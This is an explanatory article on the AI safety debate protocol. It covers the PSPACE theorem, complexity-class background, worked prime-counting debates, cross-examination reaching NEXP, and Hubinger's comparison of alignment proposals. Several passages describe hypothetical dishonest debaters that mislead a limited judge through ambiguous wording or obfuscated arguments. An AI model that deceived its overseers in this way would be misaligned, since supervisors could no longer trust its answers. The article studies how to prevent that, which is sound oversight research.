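# AI safety debate: the PSPACE argument and the obfuscated arguments problem

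## The debate game and the complexity terms needed to analyse it

AI safety debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot check. Two AI systems argue about a question before a weaker judge, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They described a game that people could play and proved a theorem about an idealised version of it. Much of the later research concerns how far the theorem still holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

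Debate is meant to help people train AI systems on tasks whose outputs they cannot reliably judge alone. Developers train many AI systems by showing outputs to people and reinforcing the ones people rate highly, which works only while people can tell good outputs from bad. For some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, a person can demonstrate what is wanted. A person cannot demonstrate a backflip for an oddly shaped robot, but can recognise a good one. In harder tasks, the answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A developer could train a second system to point out flaws, but the person may then need help judging whether an alleged flaw is real. Irving and colleagues present debate as the natural limit of this regress.

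Mathematicians ran into the difficulty in October 2026, when OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems. The next day, the computer scientist Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, found the paper that solved it unreadable without AI help. Mathematicians can use a program called Lean to certify a formal proof that no person has read. This matters for proofs as long as the one in Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which runs to 17.4 million lines of code. But no program can certify the answer to "Should we interview this applicant?", where the standard of success is what a well-informed person would think.

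In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the term "robust delegation" for the general problem of an agent handing its goals to a successor much more intelligent than itself. Research on debate approaches the same problem by proving theorems about a particular game. Irving and colleagues describe debate as a close relative of amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of AI answers to its subquestions.

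### The rules

The simplest version has two debaters, conventionally Alice and Bob, and goes as follows.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

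The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". After training, the debate is optional. The system can stop after step 2 and give its answer, since the prospect of a debate has already shaped that answer.

Some of the rules differ from those of a courtroom or a school debating society. If Alice gives the right answer, Bob can give it too, rather than having to defend a false one. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues concede that human judges may find this unintuitive, because a judge who hears one moving argument and one misleading one will be tempted to keep believing the moving one. When an argument rests on many pieces of weak evidence, they propose that debaters state their confidence in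 each piece, so that an opponent can attack it only for overconfidence.

Some questions are too hard to settle, so the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that admission. Otherwise, a debater could always win by claiming that nobody can know. Other questions are too big to show to a person, so the debaters may reveal small parts, such as one passage of a web page. This works only if a debater cannot fake what it reveals. If the judge never sees a coin toss, for example, two debaters can argue about the result forever.

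The debate approach depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they also hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, that ordinary training can find something close to that strategy, and that debaters trained this way end up about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

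### One line of argument for the whole tree

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who decided at that point would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is a poor signal to stop, since the judge could have felt certain twice here and been missing a relevant fact both times.

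The debate left out many relevant points, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, that it is February, and that Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. A full justification of the right answer would be a tree containing every such point, every reply to it, and every reply to those replies, which is too large for anyone to read. The debate follows a single path through this tree, but that path is evidence about the rest because each debater chose its strongest move at every turn. If Alice's best objection to Bali fails, her weaker ones would presumably have failed too. For the same reason, a debater who changes the subject should lose. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Hawaii" instead of raising the passport problem, she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska, and Bob should win.

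Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A novice cannot evaluate a move by AlphaZero, a far stronger program, but can watch two copies of the program play on from that move and count the score at the end.

Bob's win is good evidence for Bali only if Alice would have found a decisive objection to Bali had one existed. Obfuscated arguments weaken this inference because both debaters may know that the argument contains an error, but neither can find where it is.

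The theory uses equilibrium to make "strongest move" precise. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. For example, if the judge can rank any two destinations correctly and both debaters name the best one, they are in equilibrium because neither gains by switching to a worse one. Some later protocols use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other gives its best reply. Alice's choice of destination is a simple example, because she has to name one that survives Bob's best reply.

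### Problems, running times and proofs

Nobody can prove a theorem about real human judges, so Irving and colleagues replace the human with a fast algorithm that can solve only a limited range of problems, and give the debaters unlimited computing power. They stress that the result is an analogy. Its terms come from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

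A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about any input of a certain kind, such as "Is this number prime?" An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length *n*, the number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*. The schoolbook method of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers runs in polynomial time because it takes about *n*² steps. Trial division, which tests whether an *n*-digit number is prime by trying every possible divisor up to its square root, does not, because it can take about 10^(*n*/2) steps. This makes it impractical for a hundred-digit number. P is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. It includes primality testing, because there are polynomial-time methods that are much faster than trial division.

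NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding out whether Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster way. But given a list of 300 names, anyone can check the friendships pair by pair. In a debate, the judge can answer questions in P alone and can settle questions in NP by checking a single AI's work.

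PSPACE is the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. An algorithm can explore the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory, so it never needs to store much more than one game, though it might run for longer than the age of the universe. The 2018 theorem shows that a polynomial-time judge watching optimal debaters can decide every problem in PSPACE.

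MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes a proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random numbers. For example, Merlin can prove that some formula half as long as a given one computes the same polynomial by writing out the shorter formula. Arthur substitutes the same random numbers into both formulas, which consist of additions and multiplications, and compares the results. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so a few trials expose a false proof almost every time. Fortnow uses the lemma for a similar test in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

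NEXP is like NP, except that the proof may be exponentially long and the checker may take exponential time. For example, suppose a map has 2ⁿ countries and is described by a short program that computes whether two given countries share a border. The problem is to decide whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A valid colouring would prove that it can, but writing the colouring down takes exponential time.

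Two guarantees recur in every protocol. Completeness means that an honest party defending a true answer succeeds, and soundness means that a dishonest party defending a false one fails. In the formula example, completeness holds because a genuine short formula passes all of Arthur's tests. Soundness holds because, when no short formula exists, whatever Merlin writes will almost certainly fail one. Either guarantee is worthless alone: a judge who accepts everything is complete, and a judge who rejects everything is sound. (The "complete" in "NP-complete" is an unrelated use of the word. It marks the hardest problems in NP, those for which a fast algorithm would yield fast algorithms for all the others.)

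An oracle is a black box that answers queries in one step. Given an oracle for whether a network contains 300 mutual friends, an algorithm can find such a group by removing users one at a time, asking whether the remaining network still contains one, and putting the user back if the answer is no. The users left at the end are the group. In work on debate, the oracle usually stands for human judgement, which a protocol can query but whose inner workings can't be used in a proof.

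A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. Another post by Fortnow, Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), discusses a famous theorem that does not relativise. The theorem, proved around 1990, states that PSPACE equals IP, the class of problems that a single untrusted prover can settle by answering a randomised polynomial-time verifier's questions. Researchers have since built oracles relative to which a problem solvable in polynomial space has no such interactive proof. The analogous class with several provers, who cannot talk to each other, equals NEXP.

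### Which classes are known to differ

Each class in the sequence P, NP, MA, PSPACE, NEXP contains the one before it. Whether it contains anything more is usually unknown.

| Classes | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| P and NEXP | Proved different |
| NP and NEXP | Proved different |
| P and NP | Open, believed different |
| P and PSPACE | Open, believed different |
| NP and PSPACE | Open, believed different |
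| NP and MA | Conjectured equal |
| PSPACE and NEXP | Open, believed different |

The proved entries come from hierarchy theorems, which show that an algorithm with much more time can solve problems that one with less time cannot. Similar theorems hold for memory. Nobody knows how to compare time with memory well, and P versus PSPACE requires such a comparison.

If P equalled PSPACE, the judge could decide every PSPACE question without debaters, so the theorem would show no advantage for debate. A proof that P equals PSPACE would also prove that P equals NP, since NP lies between them, and Fortnow still listed P versus NP as open on 3 December 2026. A proof that P and PSPACE differ would need a technique for separating ordinary complexity classes. In a November post, Fortnow discusses the year's most important complexity result, an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP),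 and concludes that it provides no such technique.

There are partial results towards proving that P and PSPACE differ. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation of *t* steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, can run in memory proportional to √(*t* log *t*). Constants aside, a trillion steps would need about six million cells. Replacing the square root with arbitrarily small powers of *t* would complete the proof. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) proves that some problem solvable in memory proportional to the input length *n* cannot be solved by any randomised or quantum multitape machine whose running time grows more slowly than *n*√(log *n*). That is barely more than the time needed to read the input, and far from ruling out *n*², let alone every polynomial.

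The case for P ≠ PSPACE rests mostly on belief, but the belief is strong because P ≠ PSPACE follows from P ≠ NP. Fortnow is confident of P ≠ NP and does not expect to live to see a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability at 96% and would not rule out a proof within days. His figure was 97% until October, when OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. This 1999 conjecture held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, needs time exponential in the number of variables. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm does not refute P ≠ NP, because it is still far from polynomial and does not speed up every problem in NP.

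## Why a polynomial-time judge can decide PSPACE questions

Irving and colleagues start with a judge working alone, then let the debaters make more and more statements to see how much they add. The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, *H*, which reads the question *q* and whatever the debaters have written, and answers yes or no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, both with unlimited computing power.

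If the debaters make no statements, the judge can decide exactly the problems in P. If Alice makes one statement, she can give a proof *x* for the judge to check, which extends this to the problems in NP.

In a debate with two statements, Alice speaks first and Bob replies. Suppose the question is whether a smaller circuit could do the same job as a given one. Alice writes down a smaller circuit. The judge cannot confirm that the two circuits always agree, since a circuit with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ possible settings. But if they ever disagree, Bob can write down a setting that shows it, and the judge can run both circuits on that setting. So Alice wins if there is a smaller circuit *x* such that for all settings *y* the outputs match. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 11*, swap the roles, so that Bob names the smaller circuit and Alice looks for the disagreement.

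Problems of the form "there is an *x* such that for all *y*" make up the class Σ₂P. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) recounts that Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer defined such classes in 1972 after trying to classify a similar problem, deciding whether a formula has no shorter equivalent. Neither that problem nor its opposite seemed to belong in NP.

Each further statement adds another "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀). A fixed number of statements gives one level of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. If the number may grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE. Irving and colleagues pair each class with a way of training AI systems:

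| Statements | Alice can win when | Class | Training counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| *n*, fixed | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | Σₙ​P | *n*-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

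If P equals NP, then every level of the polynomial hierarchy equals P, and a debate with a fixed number of statements doesn't let the judge decide any more questions than it could alone. A debate might still help if the number of statements grows with the length of the question.

The cap on length matters too. Deciding who wins a game of checkers on a board of any size is a PSPACE problem if the rules limit the number of turns to a polynomial in the size of the board. Fortnow notes that without a limit, the problem is among the hardest in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

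A real debate may be too short to settle its question. Irving and colleagues describe how Alice could then defend saying that she doesn't know the answer. Suppose the debaters have 100 moves to settle who wins some game, and Alice claims that the game will go on too long to resolve. They then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Bob refutes her if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, Alice has shown that the result depends on longer lines of play.

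### The proof in both directions

The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer. Irving and colleagues prove it in two sentences because the hard part is a textbook result, which shows that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a formula like the one in the last row of the table.

The fact that a polynomial-time judge can decide PSPACE questions was known decades before AI debate. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved a version of it in the 1970s. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) generalized it by defining a machine that can alternate between "there is" steps and "for all" steps, and proving that it can do in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary computer can do in polynomial memory. In 2005 Fortnow explained this result as a game in which two players take turns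 writing bits and a polynomial-time judge picks the winner. This is essentially the debate game. Irving and colleagues added the idea of training AI systems to play it.

One half of the proof shows that no such debate can decide questions outside PSPACE. A debate of 100 one-bit statements has 2¹⁰⁰ possible transcripts, and an algorithm can determine who wins with best play by checking them in order. It runs the judge at the end of each transcript. On Alice's turns, it marks the position as a win for her if at least one of her moves leads to a win, and it does the same for Bob on his turns. As with Go, the algorithm can reuse its memory from one line of play to the next. It stores only the current line and the results so far along it, so the memory it needs grows only with the length of one debate.

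The other half is that a debate can settle any computation that fits in polynomial memory. Take a program that uses *m* bits of memory, and call the complete state of the program at one moment a snapshot. (Here *m* includes the bits that record which instruction comes next.) There are at most 2*ᵐ* snapshots. A program that halts never visits the same one twice, since it would then loop forever, so it must finish within 2*ᵐ* steps. Suppose also that the program wipes its memory before answering yes, so that only one snapshot means "yes". Alice's claim is that the program gets from the starting snapshot to the "yes" snapshot in at most 2*ᵐ* steps. The debate goes like this:

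1. Alice writes down a snapshot that, she says, the program passes through at the midpoint.
2. Bob disputes either the half before the midpoint or the half after it.
3. The disputed half becomes the new claim, with half as many steps, and they repeat.
4. After *m* rounds, the claim covers at most one step. The judge runs the program for that step and sees whether Alice is right.

Barrington and Maciel call this the Savitch game, after an earlier theorem about memory whose proof uses the same halving.

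If Alice's claim is true, she can name the real midpoint, so both halves are true and Bob has to dispute a true claim. The same happens in every round, so the claim the judge finally checks is true and Alice wins. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob disputes a false half each time, so the judge ends up checking a false claim and Alice loses. Alice can therefore force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

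The debate is short because the number of steps in dispute halves in every round. Chandra and colleagues found that the time an alternating machine needs grows at most as the square of the program's memory. If the program has *m* bits of memory, there are about *m* rounds, and each involves a snapshot of about *m* bits. A program with 1,000 bits of memory could run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹. A debate about its answer takes 1,000 rounds and about a million bits of writing, and then the judge runs the program for a single step.

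### Counting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with counting primes. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, with four in the range 1–8 and three in 9–16. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second, and Alice has to split that range in two and give a count for each part. The debate could continue as follows.

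| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge checks, finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner.

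The judge only had to check in each round that Alice's two counts added up to the count she was defending, and test one number at the end. Alice could have placed her extra prime at any of the ten non-primes up to 16, but she had to place it somewhere for her counts to add up. Her best strategy is to give the true total at the start, since Bob then has no winning reply.

With this method, counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 halvings and one primality test on a number of at most 31 digits. The fastest direct method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵. Debate can handle any count in which the judge can check each item quickly, even if the collection is exponentially large. Some of these counts are very hard. In the November post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow cites Toda's theorem that an algorithm for all such counts could also solve every problem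 in the polynomial hierarchy. Nobody knows whether all such counts can be done in polynomial time.

Counting suits the method because the parts combine by addition. Many judgements instead require weighing several lines of evidence. Alice could summarise the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of it, and the debate would again narrow to a single consideration. Irving and colleagues write that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by an operation as simple as addition, but may not give the right answer in general.

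### Why both debaters have to play optimally

Suppose Bob had disputed Alice's first count, four primes in 1–8, which is correct. Alice would have answered truthfully for the rest of the debate, which might have ended with her claim that 7 is prime. The judge would have checked this claim, found it true and declared Alice the winner, although her total was wrong.

Only one of the sixteen possible endings exposes Alice's lie. If Bob picked halves at random, he would reach it one time in sixteen, or one time in 2¹⁰⁰ in the debate about primes up to 2¹⁰⁰. So the judge learns almost nothing about the total from the final check alone. The check is evidence only because Bob knew which half had a false count at every step, which required knowing the true counts. Debaters with limited computing power may not know them.

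Alice can also lose when her total is correct. If she says six but splits it into three and three, both halves are wrong, and Bob can win by disputing either.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) therefore distinguishes an answer that is correct under optimal play from one that the judge can verify. The theorem is about answers that are correct under optimal play. If the judge doesn't assume optimal play and accepts only what it can verify, debate reaches NP rather than PSPACE.

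In the discussion below Hubinger's post, one commenter argued that if physical machines can solve only problems in P, and P differs from PSPACE, then no machine can play these games optimally. A safety argument that assumes optimal play would then not apply to any real machine. Another commenter replied that the classes are only an analogy. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete, and cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes do describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, not what a particular person or machine can do. But a weaker form of the objection still holds, because the proof gives no guarantee about debaters who sometimes pick the wrong half.

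Irving and colleagues likewise concede that no practical system will play optimally, so what matters is how nearly optimal debaters behave. They hope such debaters would still try to be honest and would only miss some arguments, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also do not expect any practical learning algorithm to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take the theorem to show that the judge's feedback need not limit a system's abilities, at least in theory.

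The theorem also assumes a judge who is limited but never makes mistakes. People make mistakes, and they tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues think debate works above some level of judging ability, but they leave open whether people reach it.

### How little the judge has to read

A judge who can follow only a small part of a debate at a time can still decide PSPACE questions. Irving and colleagues imagine a 100-statement debate in which the judge understands only three consecutive statements at once. In the prime-counting debate, the judge needs only the current claim and Alice's next split.

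If Alice changed the claim between rounds, Bob could object and the judge could check that one place. Barrington and Maciel point out that the judge has to settle at most one such objection per game, because whoever is wrong loses immediately.

The judge may not even need to understand the terms in the argument. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma. Bob defends the lemma, and they eventually agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that the conclusion follows, and rule for Bob. Alice can't then reject one of the earlier statements, because she has already committed to where the first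 mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, since a judge who checks only the form of an argument might miss a hidden flaw. They also suspect that people who see only a small part of a debate would make more errors.

In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that a judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE while reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the debate is. This judge is always right when the true answer is yes and Alice plays correctly, and has a limited chance of error when the answer is no. The debaters have to write their statements in an error-correcting code, which spreads any change across much of the text, so that a few random samples are likely to catch it.

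*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result for a judge who uses no randomness. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have done to reach a verdict. Bob either accepts the calculation or writes down the location of one step that does not follow from the steps before it. The judge reads the location and then three bits: the result of the disputed step and its two inputs. If the calculation has a million steps, the location takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all.

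In general, the number of bits the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems a judge can decide by reading so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint that depends only on the input's length. They give a figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit input. That is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit of the input, and many questions would need more. If the judge's calculation took n² steps for an input of n bits, the judge would have to read about 43 bits of the debate over a million-bit input. This is still very few, but the debaters have to write out the whole calculation, and the proof again assumes that they have unlimited computing power.

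### Simulations with random steps

The midpoint protocol can also settle what happens after exponentially many steps of a simulation, such as a model of a physical process, but only if each step fully determines the next.

Suppose instead that each step is a coin toss, and the question is what typically happens in 1,000 tosses. Alice claims that all of them come up heads. Bob disputes one half, then half of that, until they reach a single toss, which Alice says came up heads. That claim is plausible, because half of all tosses come up heads. Alice has chosen the random outcomes so that each step is plausible, even though the chance of 1,000 heads in a row is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

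Irving and colleagues consider three ways to repair the protocol:

- The question could specify the random numbers in advance, which makes the simulation deterministic again and preserves the theorem. But the debaters would then have to predict the result of those particular numbers, which practical systems probably could not learn to do, especially if the process is chaotic.
- Bob could point to a quantity that behaves implausibly. In the coin example, he could use the share of heads, which should stay near one half. Irving and colleagues do not believe that such a quantity exists in every case.
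- Bob could present another plausible run of the simulation that leads to a different conclusion. This would show that single runs cannot settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a perfectly reasonable run.

The paper leaves the problem open. It also notes that simple statistical questions need more rounds than one might expect. To debate the average of a million measurements, the debaters would halve the data repeatedly until one measurement remained, which takes 20 rounds. They would also need to describe each subset in a way a person could understand.

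### Amplification reaches the same class

In amplification, the person combines the AI system's answers to subquestions, and the system learns to give the combined answer directly, so that it can then help with harder questions. To count the primes up to 16, the person would ask for the number of primes in each half of the range and add the two results. The system would answer each of those questions the same way, splitting the range until it reached single numbers.

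The proof above already contains this process. Its algorithm searches every possible debate recursively, working out each position from the positions below it, and the depth of the recursion is the length of the debate. PSPACE therefore has two equivalent definitions, and Irving and colleagues match each definition to one of the methods.

| | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of PSPACE | Adversarial games of polynomial length | Recursion of polynomial depth |
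| Who chooses the subquestions | The opposing debater | A system trained on subquestions written by people |
| Feedback | On the whole debate | On each step |
| Simplest form of training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised learning |
| Main assumption | Lying is harder than refuting a lie | Lying is harder than questioning a lie |

The limit on depth is essential. Hubinger gives a separate proof that amplification reaches PSPACE, in which the person runs a program for one step and asks the AI system what happens from there. That recursion can be exponentially deep, because the program may take exponentially many steps. Hubinger later added a note that the result was out of date and linked to a second post, which raises the class to EXP. Chandra and colleagues had proved the corresponding fact about alternating machines, which can solve exactly the problems in EXP when they have polynomial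 memory and no time limit.

Two methods that can decide the same class of questions may differ in how many steps they need. Suppose a person can compare any two holiday destinations and wants the best of a million. A debate needs only Alice's choice and Bob's reply. Amplification has to compare the destinations in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on for about 20 levels. Debate also works when no person could think of the right subquestion, because Bob has to find it. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage if developers trained its subquestion-asking system to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would make that system an opponent much like Bob.

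## How cross-examination and human judgement change the result

The midpoint debate works only if Alice can write down the whole state of the program. If the state is too big for that, she has to describe it, and a short description can fit many different states. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues met a similar problem when they had people debate physics puzzles at OpenAI in late 2019 (*Writeup*). Their debaters had 250 characters for an argument, so even the honest ones used ambiguous phrases, and the dishonest ones took advantage of the ambiguity.

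Barnes and colleagues illustrate the trick with primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She counts three up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the second count, Alice says that her range includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If he disputes the addition, she says that the range starts after 5, so she hasn't counted 5 twice. The two defences contradict each other, but each works on its own, and a judge who looks only at the disputed point sees only one of them.

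Here Bob could ask what "between" means before choosing his target. Other phrases are harder to pin down. In a puzzle about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the displacement due to the iceberg" might cover the ice alone or the ice and the air. It might depend on the volume below the waterline or on the weight, and might include displaced air as well as displaced water. If every clarification needs its own clarification, the exchange soon becomes too long for the judge to read.

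### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and colleagues propose cross-examination as a remedy. Bob can question a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made a claim, then quote the exchange to the judge. The copy has seen none of the later moves, so it cannot tell which part of the argument Bob means to attack. A developer can easily make such a copy of an AI system by running the same model on the transcript up to that point. In a debate between people, a teammate who left the room earlier could play the copy.

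In the prime example, Bob asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the two ranges overlap and Alice's addition is wrong. If it says no, the range contains only one prime, 7, and her count is wrong. Bob may question the copy roughly ten times and choose which answers to quote, so if its answers vary, he can show the judge two that conflict.

Alice could also evade a question, for instance by replying that it is badly framed. But she then cannot base her argument on the claim the question was about, because Bob can quote her refusal to stand by it. Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about cross-examination, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

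### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also lets a polynomial-time judge decide any question in NEXP, rather than only those in PSPACE. For example, in the earlier problem of three-colouring a map of 2ⁿ countries described by a short program, Alice claims that a valid colouring exists. She cannot write it down, but saved copies of her can answer questions about it.

1. Bob names two neighbouring countries.
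2. The judge runs the short program to confirm that they share a border.
3. The judge asks one copy of Alice for the colour of the first country and another copy for the colour of the second.
4. If the colours match, Bob wins.

If a valid colouring exists, Alice can choose one before the debate. All her copies answer from it, so they never give two neighbours the same colour.

Suppose instead that no valid colouring exists. Each copy is given the name of one country and has to answer from that name alone, so the answers together form a fixed colouring of the whole map. That colouring must give two neighbouring countries the same colour, and Bob names them. If the copies answer at random, Bob can ask several of them about the same country until two disagree. Without saved copies, Alice would hear both questions and could always name two different colours.

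For *n* = 100 the map has about 10³⁰ countries, but the judge reads only two 100-bit names and two colours. Every problem in NEXP can be rewritten as a question about such a map. Barnes and colleagues argue directly from a computation whose state is too large to write down. Bob asks a copy for single bits of the state at any point in the computation, and uses the answers to keep disputing whichever half of the computation is wrong until one faulty step remains.

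Cross-examination resembles a technique from the older theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions two cooperating provers who cannot hear each other. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) compares this to police interrogation. In debate, the copies of Alice take the place of the separated provers.

Extending debate to NEXP also removes a doubt about the original theorem, which would show no advantage for debate if P equalled PSPACE. P and NEXP are known to differ, so optimal debaters who can cross-examine each other let the judge decide more problems than it could alone.

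However, the proof requires a lot of the debaters. Alice may need to have 10³⁰ colours in mind before the debate starts, and Bob has to know what her copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues assume he does, since the debaters are copies of one system. But two identical systems could each work only on their own side of the argument and know little about the other's, unless they also share their internal state.

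Barnes and colleagues also worry that training might never settle down. A dishonest Alice wants her copies to agree with one another but to surprise Bob, who is also a copy of her. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical, partners lose unless they make the same move, and nobody can confer in secret. Opponents can predict any move that partners can coordinate on. The researchers think this game has no equilibrium for training to reach.

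### Hubinger's catalogue of proposals

In July 2020 Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compared debate with other ways of training AI systems under human supervision. It defines a proposal as "accessing" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, a person limited to polynomial time has some strategy for giving feedback under which any optimal system answers correctly. The table shows the corrected list from *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a follow-up posted six days later.

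| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Solvable in polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | "Yes" has a proof checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by any algorithm that always halts | Amplification with pointers, market making with pointers |

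In imitation learning, the system copies what a person would answer. Approval-based amplification rewards answers that the person, with the system's help, approves of. Recursive reward modelling trains systems to help people evaluate other systems. In market making, one system predicts what a person will conclude and another looks for arguments that change the prediction. Hubinger proved only that each proposal reaches at least the complexity class shown.

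The proposals in the EXP row are not limited to PSPACE because nobody writes down a whole state. The person answers questions such as "What is in memory cell *j* at step *i*?" by asking a few similar questions about step *i* − 1. Even if the program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the step number has only 31 digits, so every question stays short, although the chain of questions can be exponentially long.

A pointer is a short reference to a text, which can be any length and can itself contain pointers. With pointers, a person can carry out one step of a program by changing the symbol at the current position and passing on two pointers, one to everything left of that position and one to everything right of it. The messages never get longer, however much memory the program uses.

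The proposals at the bottom of the table reach the largest classes, but they may not be the best. In the comments on the first post, the critic who had argued that no real machine can play these games optimally said that reaching a very large class is bad news, because the safety argument then covers only machines that nobody can build. Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal behaviour need not carry over to real systems, but denied that this was necessarily bad for a proposal. Its supporters would need to find guarantees that also hold when behaviour is not optimal.

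The proofs in the two posts only cover the optimum, so Hubinger's reply describes work still to be done. Another commenter found the new proofs less convincing than the one for debate, because they rely on people and AI systems simulating a computer step by step, and nobody expects a trained system to work that way. Debate's proof relies on narrowing down a disagreement, which is also supposed to keep real debaters honest. Cross-examination does well by this standard, because Alice's trick with "between 5 and 10" needs no exponentially large object and one question to a saved copy exposes it.

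### When the judge's reasoning is a black box

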